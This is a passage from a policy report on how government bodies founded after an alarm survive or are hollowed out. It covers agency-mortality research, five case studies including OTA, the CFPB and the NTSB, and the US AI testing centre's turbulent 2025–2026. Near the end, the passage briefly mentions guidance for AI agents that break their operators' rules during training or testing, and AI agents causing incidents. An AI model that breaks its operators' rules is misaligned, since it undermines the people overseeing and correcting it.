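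Kaufman and Lewis also disagree about what counts as the death of an agency. Kaufman followed an organisation for as long as it kept an identifiable boundary, even if it moved or took a new name. Lewis also disregards a simple change of name or a transfer of the whole body, but he counts an agency as dead if its name, location and functions all change, even though its staff and some of its work may carry on. In the mid-1990s, for example, Republicans in Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines and most of its work. They also ended the National Biological Service, but most of its staff and functions went to the Geological Survey. Lewis counts both as deaths, although the second probably felt more like a reorganisation to the biologists who worked there.

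In Peters and Hogwood's figures for commerce, counting every succession as a death would raise the number of deaths from 44 to 204. The difference in definitions is also why their results can support Downs's claim that programmes persist, while Lewis's seem to refute it. The work often continues after the organisation has gone, and Lewis himself says that the US federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorised it.

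Kaufman's rate is therefore a reasonable guide to an established bureau, and Lewis's is the better guide to a new one. Glor's (2013) review of research on organisational mortality is consistent with this. Glor found 33 published studies of private, non-profit and public organisations, 21 of which passed checks for bias and outliers. The American federal government had the highest average death rate, although Glor had expected private firms to have it.

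### Hostile governments and weak legal foundations

Lewis argues that agencies die because people who failed to stop their creation later gain power and try to close them. Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, for instance, closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, whose forecasts of cotton prices had annoyed members of Congress.

To test this, Lewis recorded for each year of an agency's life whether the president and the House majority belonged to the same parties as when the agency began. He then estimated how each circumstance changed the agency's yearly risk of being abolished, holding constant others such as unemployment, war and whether the agency had its own line in the budget. A president from the other party raised the risk by about 67 per cent. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as under divided government, because an agency's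 supporters were less likely to control a branch that could protect it. A new House majority alone made little difference, but the risk more than tripled when control of the whole government passed from one party to the other.

War multiplied an agency's risk of being ended by about two and a half, since wartime presidents reorganize the government to suit the war effort. An agency can therefore end because of high alarm as well as neglect, if politicians decide that the problem now deserves something bigger.

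An agency's legal form affected its survival about as much as a hostile president did. Agencies that Congress created by statute were roughly half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action. Kaufman had found no such difference. Carpenter and Lewis split the executive group further, and their estimates imply the following relative risks.

| How the agency began | Yearly risk, with executive order set at 1 |
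|---|---|
| Presidential executive order | 1.00 |
| Order of a department | 0.68 |
| Reorganisation plan that a president sent to Congress | 0.43 |
| Statute | 0.35 |

The US centre belongs in the second row, where the risk is nearly double that of a statutory agency.

A law would not necessarily halve the danger to the US centre. Congress tends to legislate for agencies that already have strong supporters, and that support may be why those agencies survive. Carpenter and Lewis wanted to include each agency's interest-group support, but they thought it would be too demanding to measure for more than 6,500 agency-years. The best data on agency survival therefore contain no direct measure of such support, so they can't be used to separate the effect of legal form from the effect of the people who wanted the law.

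Carpenter and Lewis also found, contrary to the usual view, that politicians close fewer agencies when the budget deficit is large. A deficit about $100 billion larger, in 1995 dollars, was associated with a one-third lower yearly risk of closure. They argue that closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay, moving staff and concessions to the agency's supporters, and that its programmes usually have to be moved elsewhere. This finding is less secure than the one on legal form. It weakens when they account for the number of new agencies founded each year, and in one of their three models it is no longer statistically significant.

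### The years of greatest risk

Anthony Downs claimed in a book on bureaucracy, published five years before his article on the issue-attention cycle, that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. The theory of policy feedback suggests a similar pattern. If so, a bureau should be most likely to die in its first year.

Carpenter and Lewis proposed a different pattern, in which an agency's risk of being closed starts at zero, rises to a single peak, and then falls. In their model, politicians don't know at first whether a new agency will be competent or loyal, and they learn from rare events such as a scandal or a visible failure. Closing the agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, so it makes sense to wait for more evidence. The risk rises as bad news accumulates. It later falls because the agencies that have lasted are mostly the ones that rarely fail, and some never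 give politicians enough reason to close them.

The data fit this better than they fit Downs. The estimated risk rises at first and later declines, even after the authors allow for changes of party. Weeding out weak agencies could not by itself produce that rise, because it makes the average risk fall from the start. But the age at which the risk peaks is uncertain. It is about five years on a smoothed curve, either two or five in a model that estimates each year of age separately, and between five and twelve on the main fitted curves. The paper's conclusion gives twelve. The early rise is also less firm than the authors suggest. The odds of termination are about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first, but the difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

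An agency's risk of closing probably peaks after its first year and lasts for several more. The US centre and the UK institute, both three years old, are in the middle of the period when American agencies were most likely to close.

### Programmes and laws

A programme can outlive the agency that runs it, so programme survival has to be measured separately. In *After Enactment* (2010), the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003. They tracked spending as well as formal endings, so they could also identify programmes that shrank but survived. A programme was more likely to end or lose money when the party make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that passed it.

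This agrees with Lewis that political turnover matters, although it concerns programmes, not agencies, and focuses on Congress more than the president. Programmes appear to last longer than agencies. Patashnik and Zelizer cite an estimate that 1 per cent of spending programmes end each year in their first decade, about a quarter of Lewis's rate for agencies. At that rate, 90 per cent of programmes would last ten years, compared with 68 per cent of Lewis's agencies. For AI, this suggests that government testing of models may last longer than any particular organisation that does it.

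Survival rates also don't show whether founding something made a lasting difference. A popular policy might last for decades, but if legislators would have adopted it two years later anyway, the original decision mattered little. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff deals with this problem in *Persistence in Policy*, a study of more than 800 U.S. state policies put to close referendums since 1900.

The method, called a regression discontinuity design, compares measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed. A measure that wins 50.5 per cent of the vote has almost the same public support as one that wins 49.5 per cent, and the state's politics and the strength of the lobbies are also almost the same on average. The only systematic difference is that the first measure became law, so if the two groups fare differently decades later, the difference must be due to passage.

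Freitas-Groff found that when a measure narrowly passed rather than narrowly failed, the chance of the policy being in force was more than 40 percentage points higher 20, 40 and even 100 years later. That gap would have shrunk towards zero if losing measures had passed at a later attempt and winning ones had been repealed. He reports similar persistence for legislation in Congress and the states and for referendums in other countries.

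His explanation is that the issue loses salience after the vote, and nobody with the power to reopen it cares enough to do so. If so, fading attention protects a policy, because opponents lose interest along with supporters. For the same reason, a measure that narrowly fails tends not to become law for a long time, so a safety bill that Congress almost passes while AI is in the news may not get another serious chance for years.

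How far this extends to AI institutions depends on what happens to them when people stop paying attention. A law that forbids something stays in force. A statutory reporting duty is similar, although officials still have to enforce it. An institute needs annual funding, a director, and technical staff who could earn far more elsewhere, and it gradually loses these if ministers forget about it. The referendum results are therefore fairly encouraging about the EU's duties on AI developers and much less so about the institutes. They also concern laws that voters approved directly, which politicians may be more reluctant to repeal than a departmental order.

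### International organisations

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) covers more than 500 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815, more than a third of which had ceased to exist. Scholars had long assumed that such bodies hardly ever died, and states seldom publicise abolishing one. One can't turn that share into a yearly risk without knowing how long each organisation lived, for the same reason that the formula failed for Lewis's agencies. In later work she found that outside shocks, such as wars, were a leading cause of death, and that the organisations most likely to succumb were new, had few members or lacked a central structure.

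The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with its ten members, was all of these things when it began. The network and the summit series are too informal for most data sets of this kind, which usually cover only bodies based on a formal agreement between states. Their informality probably makes them easier to abandon than the organisations in the study, though it also means there is little to abolish.

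In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray looked for signs that international economic organisations, most of them regional, were really working towards the goals in their mandates. About 52 per cent were alive and working, and nearly 10 per cent were essentially dead. The other 38 per cent were what she called zombies, which still had offices or held meetings but made no progress towards those goals.

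An ordinary survival count would include both active organisations and zombies, giving a survival rate of about 90 per cent. Gray counts only the active ones, which make up little more than half of the total. She found that these tended to have secretariats with some freedom from their member governments and the ability to attract good staff, which depended partly on whether people wanted to live in the host city. Independence and staff are also two of the seven rows in the scorecard for AI institutions. Gray studied mostly trade bodies whose members had no urgent reason to close them, so the share of zombies among national agencies may be quite different.

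### What the rates imply for a young institute

A rough estimate for the US centre can start from Lewis's average risk of 3.8 per cent a year. Statutory agencies account for about half of the agency-years in the data and face about half the risk of the others. This implies annual risks of about 2.5 per cent for statutory agencies and 5 per cent for the rest. At 5 per cent a year, 60 per cent of agencies last ten years.

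Political circumstances change this a good deal. In 2024 the centre had a friendly president and divided government, which would put its risk at around 3 per cent. In 2025 and 2026 the other party held both the presidency and Congress, and Lewis's estimates imply a risk of 9 to 10 per cent in each year. The House was already Republican when the centre began, so the centre avoided the added risk that comes when control of the whole government passes from one party to the other. Its chance of surviving all three years would be about 0.97 × 0.905 × 0.905, or 79 per cent.

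An ordinary American agency with no statute would therefore have had about a four in five chance of surviving the same three years, so the US centre's survival can be explained without assuming it had special defenders.

The estimate is crude. It leaves out Lewis's finding that agencies are at greater risk under Republican presidents, which would raise it, and the effect of deficits, which would lower it. Recent deficits are so far beyond anything in the data that the models can't give a sensible figure for that reduction. Lewis also left out offices too small for the government's directory, and a centre with about $15 million a year might not have qualified. The UK institute resembles his sample even less, because a British government normally controls the legislature and ministers can reorganise departments with little resistance.

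Neither American study measures hollowing out. Lewis notes that he would have counted more terminations if he had included agencies whose mission had changed so much that they had become different bodies. Carpenter and Lewis excluded agencies that budget cuts had left existing in name only, partly because they believed such cases were rare and partly because deep cuts often come before formal closure. They give no count of these cases, and Gray's results are a reason to doubt that they are rare, at least outside national government. If cuts do often precede closure, an institute's budget and staff numbers give earlier warning of it than its legal status.

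Politicians may also prefer hollowing out an agency to closing it, for the same reasons Carpenter and Lewis give for why they delay closing one. Closure is costly, conspicuous and hard to reverse, while an instruction to stop publishing costs almost nothing and a later minister can withdraw it. Data of this kind record only whether each agency ended in a given calendar year, so an institute that lost half its staff in March and its right to publish in June would be counted as surviving that year.

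## Five earlier bodies founded after an alarm

The histories of five earlier bodies show some of what counts of how many institutions survived leave out, including how politicians emptied or closed an institution and who tried to stop them. The five are a congressional research office, a series of summits, a White House unit, a financial regulator and an accident investigator. Each was created, or at least given its lasting form, in response to a period of alarm, and their fates differed widely.

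### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small research agency that advised the US Congress on new technologies. One worry behind its creation was technology itself, and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* describes the polluted air, burning rivers and Cold War threats of the time. The other worry was the president's near-monopoly on expert advice, which left members of Congress to judge expensive scientific programmes on the word of the agencies that wanted to run them. As early as 1963, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, one senator complained of "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" making decisions that belonged to Congress.

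Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by passing the Technology Assessment Act in October 1972. The office had a permanent statute and a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, but it needed a new appropriation every year. The first, for 1974, was $2 million.

Over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its reports set out options without recommending one, so that members of either party could use them. This earned it respect, but few people depended on it. Its natural defenders were committee chairs, who could commission studies, and the members of its own board. Critics complained that it served only this narrow group. Even supporters said the studies often arrived after Congress had decided. Some Republicans also thought the office was biased, especially after it criticized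 President Reagan's planned missile shield in work that Senator Jesse Helms called "pernicious and distorted" in 1988.

In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers of Congress for the first time in forty years. They had promised to shrink the government and wanted to start with Congress's own budget, which included about $22 million a year for OTA. The Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls the saving "largely symbolic". Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled OTA's funding, conceded that it had done a good job. But he argued that the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies and Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could do the same work.

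The House voted to move OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service, along with most of its analysts and a smaller budget. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that the merger would harm the research service, and the final law provided only $3.6 million to close the office. Critics had raised strikingly similar objections before OTA existed, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, and more than twenty years of reports had not settled them.

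Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so OTA still exists in law, but it has no board, staff or money. In 2019 the House tried to revive it with $6 million. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* reports that the final compromise gave OTA nothing and instead added $40 million to GAO's budget. By then GAO had published 16 technology assessments and planned to expand its new science office from 49 to 140 analysts. Packard was partly right that another body could take over the work, but GAO didn't publish the first of those assessments until 2002, seven years after Congress defunded OTA.

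### The Nuclear Security Summits

In April 2009 President Obama described nuclear terrorism as the most immediate and extreme threat to global security, and set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. A year later he brought 47 governments to Washington for the first Nuclear Security Summit. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

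No treaty required any of these meetings. At each one, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, governments reviewed progress on earlier promises and made new voluntary ones, alone or in groups. A group could promise more than the full summit would have agreed to, and each summit's date gave officials a deadline, since few heads of government wanted to arrive with nothing to announce. But the series therefore depended on heads of government attending. Its defenders were mostly the officials who prepared the meetings and a few specialist organisations. In 2016 Russia, which had one of the two largest stocks of nuclear material, stayed away, and Obama was about to leave office.

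The participants ended the summit series before interest ran out. In the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016), they announced the end of the process "in this format" and adopted voluntary action plans for five existing organisations and partnerships, including the United Nations, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Interpol.

What outlasted the summits varied greatly in strength:

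- The firmest legal result was an amendment to the convention on protecting nuclear material. States had agreed it in 2005 but were slow to ratify it. NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* credits summit countries with seeking the last ratifications, which brought the total to the required 102. The amendment became binding in May 2016. It might well have got there anyway, some years later.
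- Some governments gave up dangerous material altogether. Ukraine, for example, sent away the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2012.
- Thirty-eight countries signed a pledge to put international nuclear security guidance into practice. The IAEA circulates it as an official document, so other members can still join.
- A Nuclear Security Contact Group of senior officials took over some of the follow-up. Arms Control Association's *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns* counts 29 founding members among the 52 countries at the last summit. Under the joint statement that govinfo (2016) reproduces, the group meets every year alongside the IAEA's general conference and checks whether governments have kept their promises.

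At least one of the five successors, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, could not carry on with its action plan. The United States and Russia chaired it together, and it suspended its meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The commitments that lasted best were those a government had to carry out only once, such as ratifying a treaty or shipping out uranium. Undoing them would have taken a deliberate and probably embarrassing decision. Commitments that needed work every year depended on officials who no longer had a summit to prepare for.

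### The White House pandemic office

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the Obama administration set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence inside the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and defence staff. No statute established it, and in 2018 President Trump's national security adviser folded it into another directorate. The official who ran the merged unit later said that the staff and work had continued, while Briefly's *How Trump Threw Out the Pandemic Playbook*, a digest of press coverage, describes the change as a termination. Covid-19 emerged less than two years later, and President Biden restored the directorate in 2021.

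Congress then tried to make the work more secure by creating a separate Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House, under the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022. The office opened in August 2023 and, according to AHA's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*, took over from the teams that had handled Covid-19 and mpox.

The new office coordinated other departments' plans for outbreaks. It awarded no large grants and ran no service the public used, so its defenders were mainly public-health experts and former officials. They could criticise the president but had little to bargain with.

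Time reported that the office had 18 staff in January 2025 and that more than half of them left during the change of administration. The Trump administration chose Gerald Parker, a respected biosecurity expert, to lead it. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* reports that infectious-disease experts were relieved by his selection and that he resigned a few months later. The remaining Biden staff also left, and the office was empty by the middle of 2025. The 2022 act was still in force, but the president had not filled the posts.

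Some work continued while the office was empty. A White House spokesperson said in the NOTUS article *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* that three White House councils were handling pandemic preparedness together, but former officials told NOTUS that coordination had suffered. In 2025, for example, Trump signed an order on research that can make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days for new guidelines. The guidelines were still unfinished a year later, which one former official blamed on constant staff turnover.

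In July 2026, amid outbreaks of measles, hantavirus and Ebola, the administration put Sara Brenner, a health official on loan from her department, in charge of the office. She had almost no staff, and a former White House official called her "an army of one". KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists her as director, so on paper the office resembles any other with its top post filled. Renewed alarm had brought the office from zero people to about one, compared with 15 to 20 under Biden.

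### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in response to the financial crisis of 2008, which followed years of reckless and sometimes fraudulent mortgage lending. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set up the bureau to combine consumer-protection powers from several agencies. The bureau writes rules for lenders, examines their books and takes offenders to court.

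On paper, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had the strongest protection of the five. Its funding came from the Federal Reserve, and the president could dismiss its director only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that limit in 2020, so the president could now dismiss the director, who requests the bureau's funding, for any reason.

By early 2025 the bureau had won around $20 billion in refunds and other relief for consumers. Those consumers never organised to support it, probably because most received a single small payment and few knew the bureau was responsible. Its main defenders were its staff union, Democratic politicians and state governments, all of whom could go to court or help those who did.

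Beginning in February 2025, the bureau's new leaders ordered staff to stop work, closed examinations and dismissed employees and contractors, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO Details CFPB Reorganization, Funding Cuts and Litigation* (2026) recounts. The union and other plaintiffs sued, and in March a federal judge blocked the dismissal of more than 1,400 workers. In July Congress lowered the ceiling on the bureau's funding from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, according to Orrick's *GAO issues report on status of CFPB's reorganization efforts*. The bureau's exemption from the annual budget did not protect its funding once a majority in Congress was willing to change the law.

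The administration then argued that the bureau had no money to request. The law lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". In November 2025 the Justice Department's lawyers read this as income left over after interest costs, and the Federal Reserve was running a loss by that measure. The acting director, Russell Vought, therefore declined to request more funds. The judge in the union's case called the government's notice of this a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau, as Mealey's reported in *CFPB Firings Preliminary Injunction Clarified After En Banc Rehearing Granted* (2026). By September 2026 three federal judges had rejected the argument, according to Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute*. The third judge ruled for 22 states and the District of Columbia, and Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero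 Out Funds* (2026) notes that her decision was the first to rest partly on the Constitution.

The administration had wanted to dismiss up to 90 per cent of the staff. In the spring of 2026 it asked an appeals court to let it cut the workforce from 1,174 to 556 instead, as Bloomberg Law reported in *CFPB Gives Court New Plan to Fire Half of Remaining Staff* (2026). The court refused to allow immediate cuts and sent the plan back to the trial judge. She paused the dispute until 60 days after the Senate confirms a new director, or until 3 January 2027 if that comes sooner, according to Orrick's *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation* (2026). The bureau had justified the plan by citing its lower funding ceiling. But in July its chief financial officer told the judge that it could afford its existing staff indefinitely, Banking Dive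 reported.

So by late 2026 the bureau still had a statute, money and most of a workforce. Its output had largely gone. The newsletter Popular Information, in *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*, quotes figures from a GAO report of December 2026:

| Measure | Before 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,748 in January 2025 | 1,069 in July 2026 |
| New enforcement actions | About 29 a year | 1 between April 2025 and October 2026 |
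| Examinations under way | | 83 per cent closed |
| Enforcement cases under way | | 57 per cent dismissed or withdrawn |

At its old rate the bureau would have started more than 40 enforcement actions in that period. The one it did start ended in a $1 fine. The company was bankrupt, and even a penalty that small allowed its customers to claim from the bureau's fund for victims.

The bureau still does some work, so Popular Information goes a little too far in concluding that it "is no longer functioning". According to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*, the bureau told Congress that it prefers voluntary repayment to lawsuits, and that in one case it obtained more than $250,000 for over 2,000 customers without bringing an action. It also reported a new campaign against banks that refuse customers for political or religious reasons. The bureau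 has been severely weakened and partly converted to other purposes. The courts could order it to keep its employees and request its funding, but they had much less power to make it investigate a bank.

The CFPB's prospects have improved somewhat since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Maxine Waters, who hopes to lead the House committee that oversees the bureau, wants to restore it. But National Law Review's *Maxine Waters' Blueprint for the House Financial Services Committee* considers a law to restore it unlikely without support from Republicans and the president. Some of the bureau's work has moved elsewhere. Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026) describes private lawyers organising to bring the cases the bureau dropped, and Money Talks News' *Trump's CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions* reports that state agencies have hired its former staff.

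### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft, rail, ship and other transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. It opened in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew out in flight, and the board recommended changes to the door. The aviation regulator settled for an informal arrangement with the manufacturer. In March 1974 another DC-10's cargo door failed near Paris, killing all 346 people aboard. That year's Independent Safety Board Act separated the board entirely from the department so that it could criticise other agencies more freely.

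The board has a permanent statute and annual funding, the same combination that failed to save OTA. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. It has many more defenders than OTA had. Airlines, manufacturers and unions take part in its investigations, and cooperating is safer for them because the law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Since 1996 the board has also coordinated help for the families of people killed in air disasters, and some of these relatives have become effective campaigners for safety.

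Having no regulatory power is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency to survive, though it is a common explanation for the NTSB's long life. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates companies and is older than the NTSB, while Congress closed OTA even though it had no power over companies. Investigating without regulating must still spare the NTSB some enemies, because a company that dislikes a recommendation can fight the regulator who might impose it.

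Another explanation is that accidents keep happening and renew the demand for answers. The history of an earlier investigative body, the Air Safety Board, offers some support for this. Congress created it as an independent board in 1938, three years after a plane crash killed a senator. President Roosevelt abolished it in June 1940 and gave its work to the body that regulated the airlines. At the time, American airlines had gone more than a year without a fatal accident. That run ended in August, when a crash killed another senator.

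The NTSB has lasted through a much longer quiet period. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash on a major American passenger airline killed more than one person, and Congress kept renewing the board's mandate. But the board always had work because its remit is wide. It also handled train derailments, ship collisions and, in a typical year, more than a thousand small-aircraft accidents.

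Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, on the NTSB's model, to investigate explosions and leaks at industrial plants. It does not regulate, and it has many accidents to investigate. Yet it did not open until 1998 because it lacked money, and both Trump administrations proposed closing it. Recurring accidents probably help an investigator survive, but they do not make it secure. The NTSB also benefits from an industry that needs passengers' trust and from legislators who fly often.

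Even the NTSB's independence has limits. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, a Democratic member, well before his term was due to end.

### Comparing the five

| Body | Alarm | Legal basis and money | Main defenders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Pollution, Cold War technology, presidential control of expertise | Statute; annual funding | Committee chairs and its own board | Congress removed its money in 1995; the statute remains |
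| Nuclear Security Summits | Nuclear terrorism | None; voluntary promises | Officials and specialist organisations | Planned end in 2016; a treaty amendment and a contact group continued |
| White House pandemic office | Ebola, then Covid-19 | None at first; statute from 2022 | Public-health experts and former officials | Empty by mid-2025; one official leading it from July 2026 |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Financial crisis of 2008 | Statute; funding through the Federal Reserve | Staff union, states, Democrats in Congress | Most staff remain; little enforcement |
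| National Transportation Safety Board | Air disasters | Statute; annual funding | Airlines, unions, victims' families, Congress | Still investigating, with its mandate intact |

These cases illustrate causes but don't prove them. They were chosen because they ended differently, so they can't show how common each ending is. They also can't isolate a single cause, and neither could the airline and tax reforms. For instance, OTA may have closed because it had a narrower clientele than the NTSB, or because it belonged to Congress, where a new majority could close it without the president's help.

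With that caution, the clearest warning for AI bodies is that a statute may not protect them. Four of the five bodies had one by the end, and three of those four lost their money, staff or most of their output while it remained in force. Comparing the pandemic office with the CFPB suggests that a statute is more useful when it imposes a definite duty that somebody can enforce in court. The CFPB's law imposed a definite duty to fund it, and employees and states could persuade a court that a breach harmed them. When the pandemic office emptied, nobody outside the White House had lost a job or a payment that a court could restore. A law to protect the US centre would therefore do more if it included specific duties, such as publishing test results by a fixed date, and gave somebody outside the department the right to enforce them.

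OTA's experience also applies fairly well to AI safety institutes. Each institute gives technical advice to a small group of officials, and its critics can claim that an intelligence agency or a private laboratory could do the same. Access to unreleased models gives the institutes one advantage that OTA lacked, but developers provide much of that access voluntarily and could offer it to another body.

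The nuclear summits are a less reliable guide. Their organisers could hand work to the IAEA, which had existed since 1957, and push for ratification of an amendment that governments had already agreed. The AI summits have no comparable agency or treaty. A government also needs to ship out its uranium only once, whereas a promise to test AI models requires testing each new model.

The CFPB's enemies included companies it had fined or sued, so its troubles are a better guide for an AI institute with enforcement powers than for one that offers voluntary tests.

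The NTSB is the most attractive model and probably the hardest to copy. AI institutes do most of their work before a release, not after an accident. Incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face could create steadier demand for investigations. An air crash usually leaves wreckage that federal investigators have a legal right to examine. But much of the evidence about an AI incident is in the developer's records, and an investigator who needs the company's permission to read them can't promise the public an independent answer.

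## The American testing centre

The US centre began in November 2023 as an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The department announced it at the Bletchley Park summit. In late 2026 it was still part of NIST, had no statute establishing it, and received the same annual appropriation. But it was on its third official name, it had no permanent director, and the White House had taken much more control of its work.

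### The closure that never came

In 2024 the centre, then called an institute, drafted guidelines for developers and began testing models before their release. Most of the large American developers worked with it, but Elon Musk's xAI did not. The institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude and then OpenAI's o1. UK AISI published their joint work on o1 in December. The developers took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn at any time.

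The institute survived President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order in January 2025, but a month later Meyer (2025) called it "effectively done for" in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. According to press reports, NIST was about to dismiss as many as 500 of its roughly 3,400 staff, including the probationary employees who made up most of the institute. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST's director had left at the start of the year.

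The institute survived, and it is not clear why. The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach based on standards, as in cybersecurity. The institute wrote voluntary guidelines, which fitted that approach well. Advocacy groups protested that closing it would save very little money and would help China. Perhaps, too, nobody senior had ever decided to close it.

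### New tasks from a new administration

At the end of May 2025, the administration planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and leave its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Within a week, Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), that the core mission would continue.

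The department made the centre the government's main contact for companies that want their commercial AI systems tested. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the name the centre adopted in the autumn of 2026 and lists its other tasks. The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, check foreign systems for back doors, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

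In July 2025 the White House gave the centre more work in its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for the whole government. It told the centre to work with developers to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, and to assess Chinese models. It also asked NIST and the centre to work out how organisations should respond when AI systems malfunction or cause harm. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that more than 400 people attended the resulting workshop in May 2026.

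These tasks probably protected the centre better than the protests did. The administration had inherited an office founded for its predecessor's reasons, but by the summer of 2025 it had its own reasons to keep the office. The centre received the tasks while officials were paying little attention to AI safety, so renewed alarm can't explain them.

### A bad year at the centre

According to NIST, the centre's work in early 2026 included an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, and an arrangement to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI systems before federal employees use them.

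In April the department hired Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Chris Fall took over the same month.

In May the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal can hide what a model can do. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. NIST did not list the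 evaluations, so outsiders can't check the count or judge how thorough the evaluations were. Later that month the department removed a section about the agreements from its website without explanation.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's account of the report, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

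The halt was narrower than it first appeared. On 17 July the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It reported that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model released six months earlier (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). That month the centre and the British institute also assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October the centre, working with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

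The centre published two assessments in July, so the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) goes too far in saying that it "has stopped publishing its research". Both assessments concerned Chinese models, which suggests that the pause either covered only American models or allowed exceptions for foreign ones. The lack of reports on American models is still a serious gap, because American companies make the most capable models and American AI agents caused the summer's worst incidents. The original reason for the pause has also weakened. The White House had finished its voluntary testing framework by early August, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, but three months later the centre had not resumed publishing the missing reports.

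Fall resigned in July, about three months after he started. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a successor within weeks (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and still held the post in November.

The centre also had trouble getting its results used. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before the government restricted it. But the decision came out of a struggle among people closer to the president, including the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. Transformer also found that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their newest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US centre.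 This may understate the centre's work, since companies can't publish classified findings.

In 2025, when few officials cared about AI safety, the centre kept its budget and gained tasks. In 2026, as officials became alarmed, it lost two directors and the freedom to publish much of its work. This is the opposite of what we would expect if institutions simply weakened as attention faded. Testing AI models had become important enough for more powerful offices to want control of it, which fits Lewis's finding that agencies are at greater risk in wartime. But the quarrel with Anthropic is a separate cause, and it probably explains Burns's removal better than the general alarm does.

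### Ten million dollars a year

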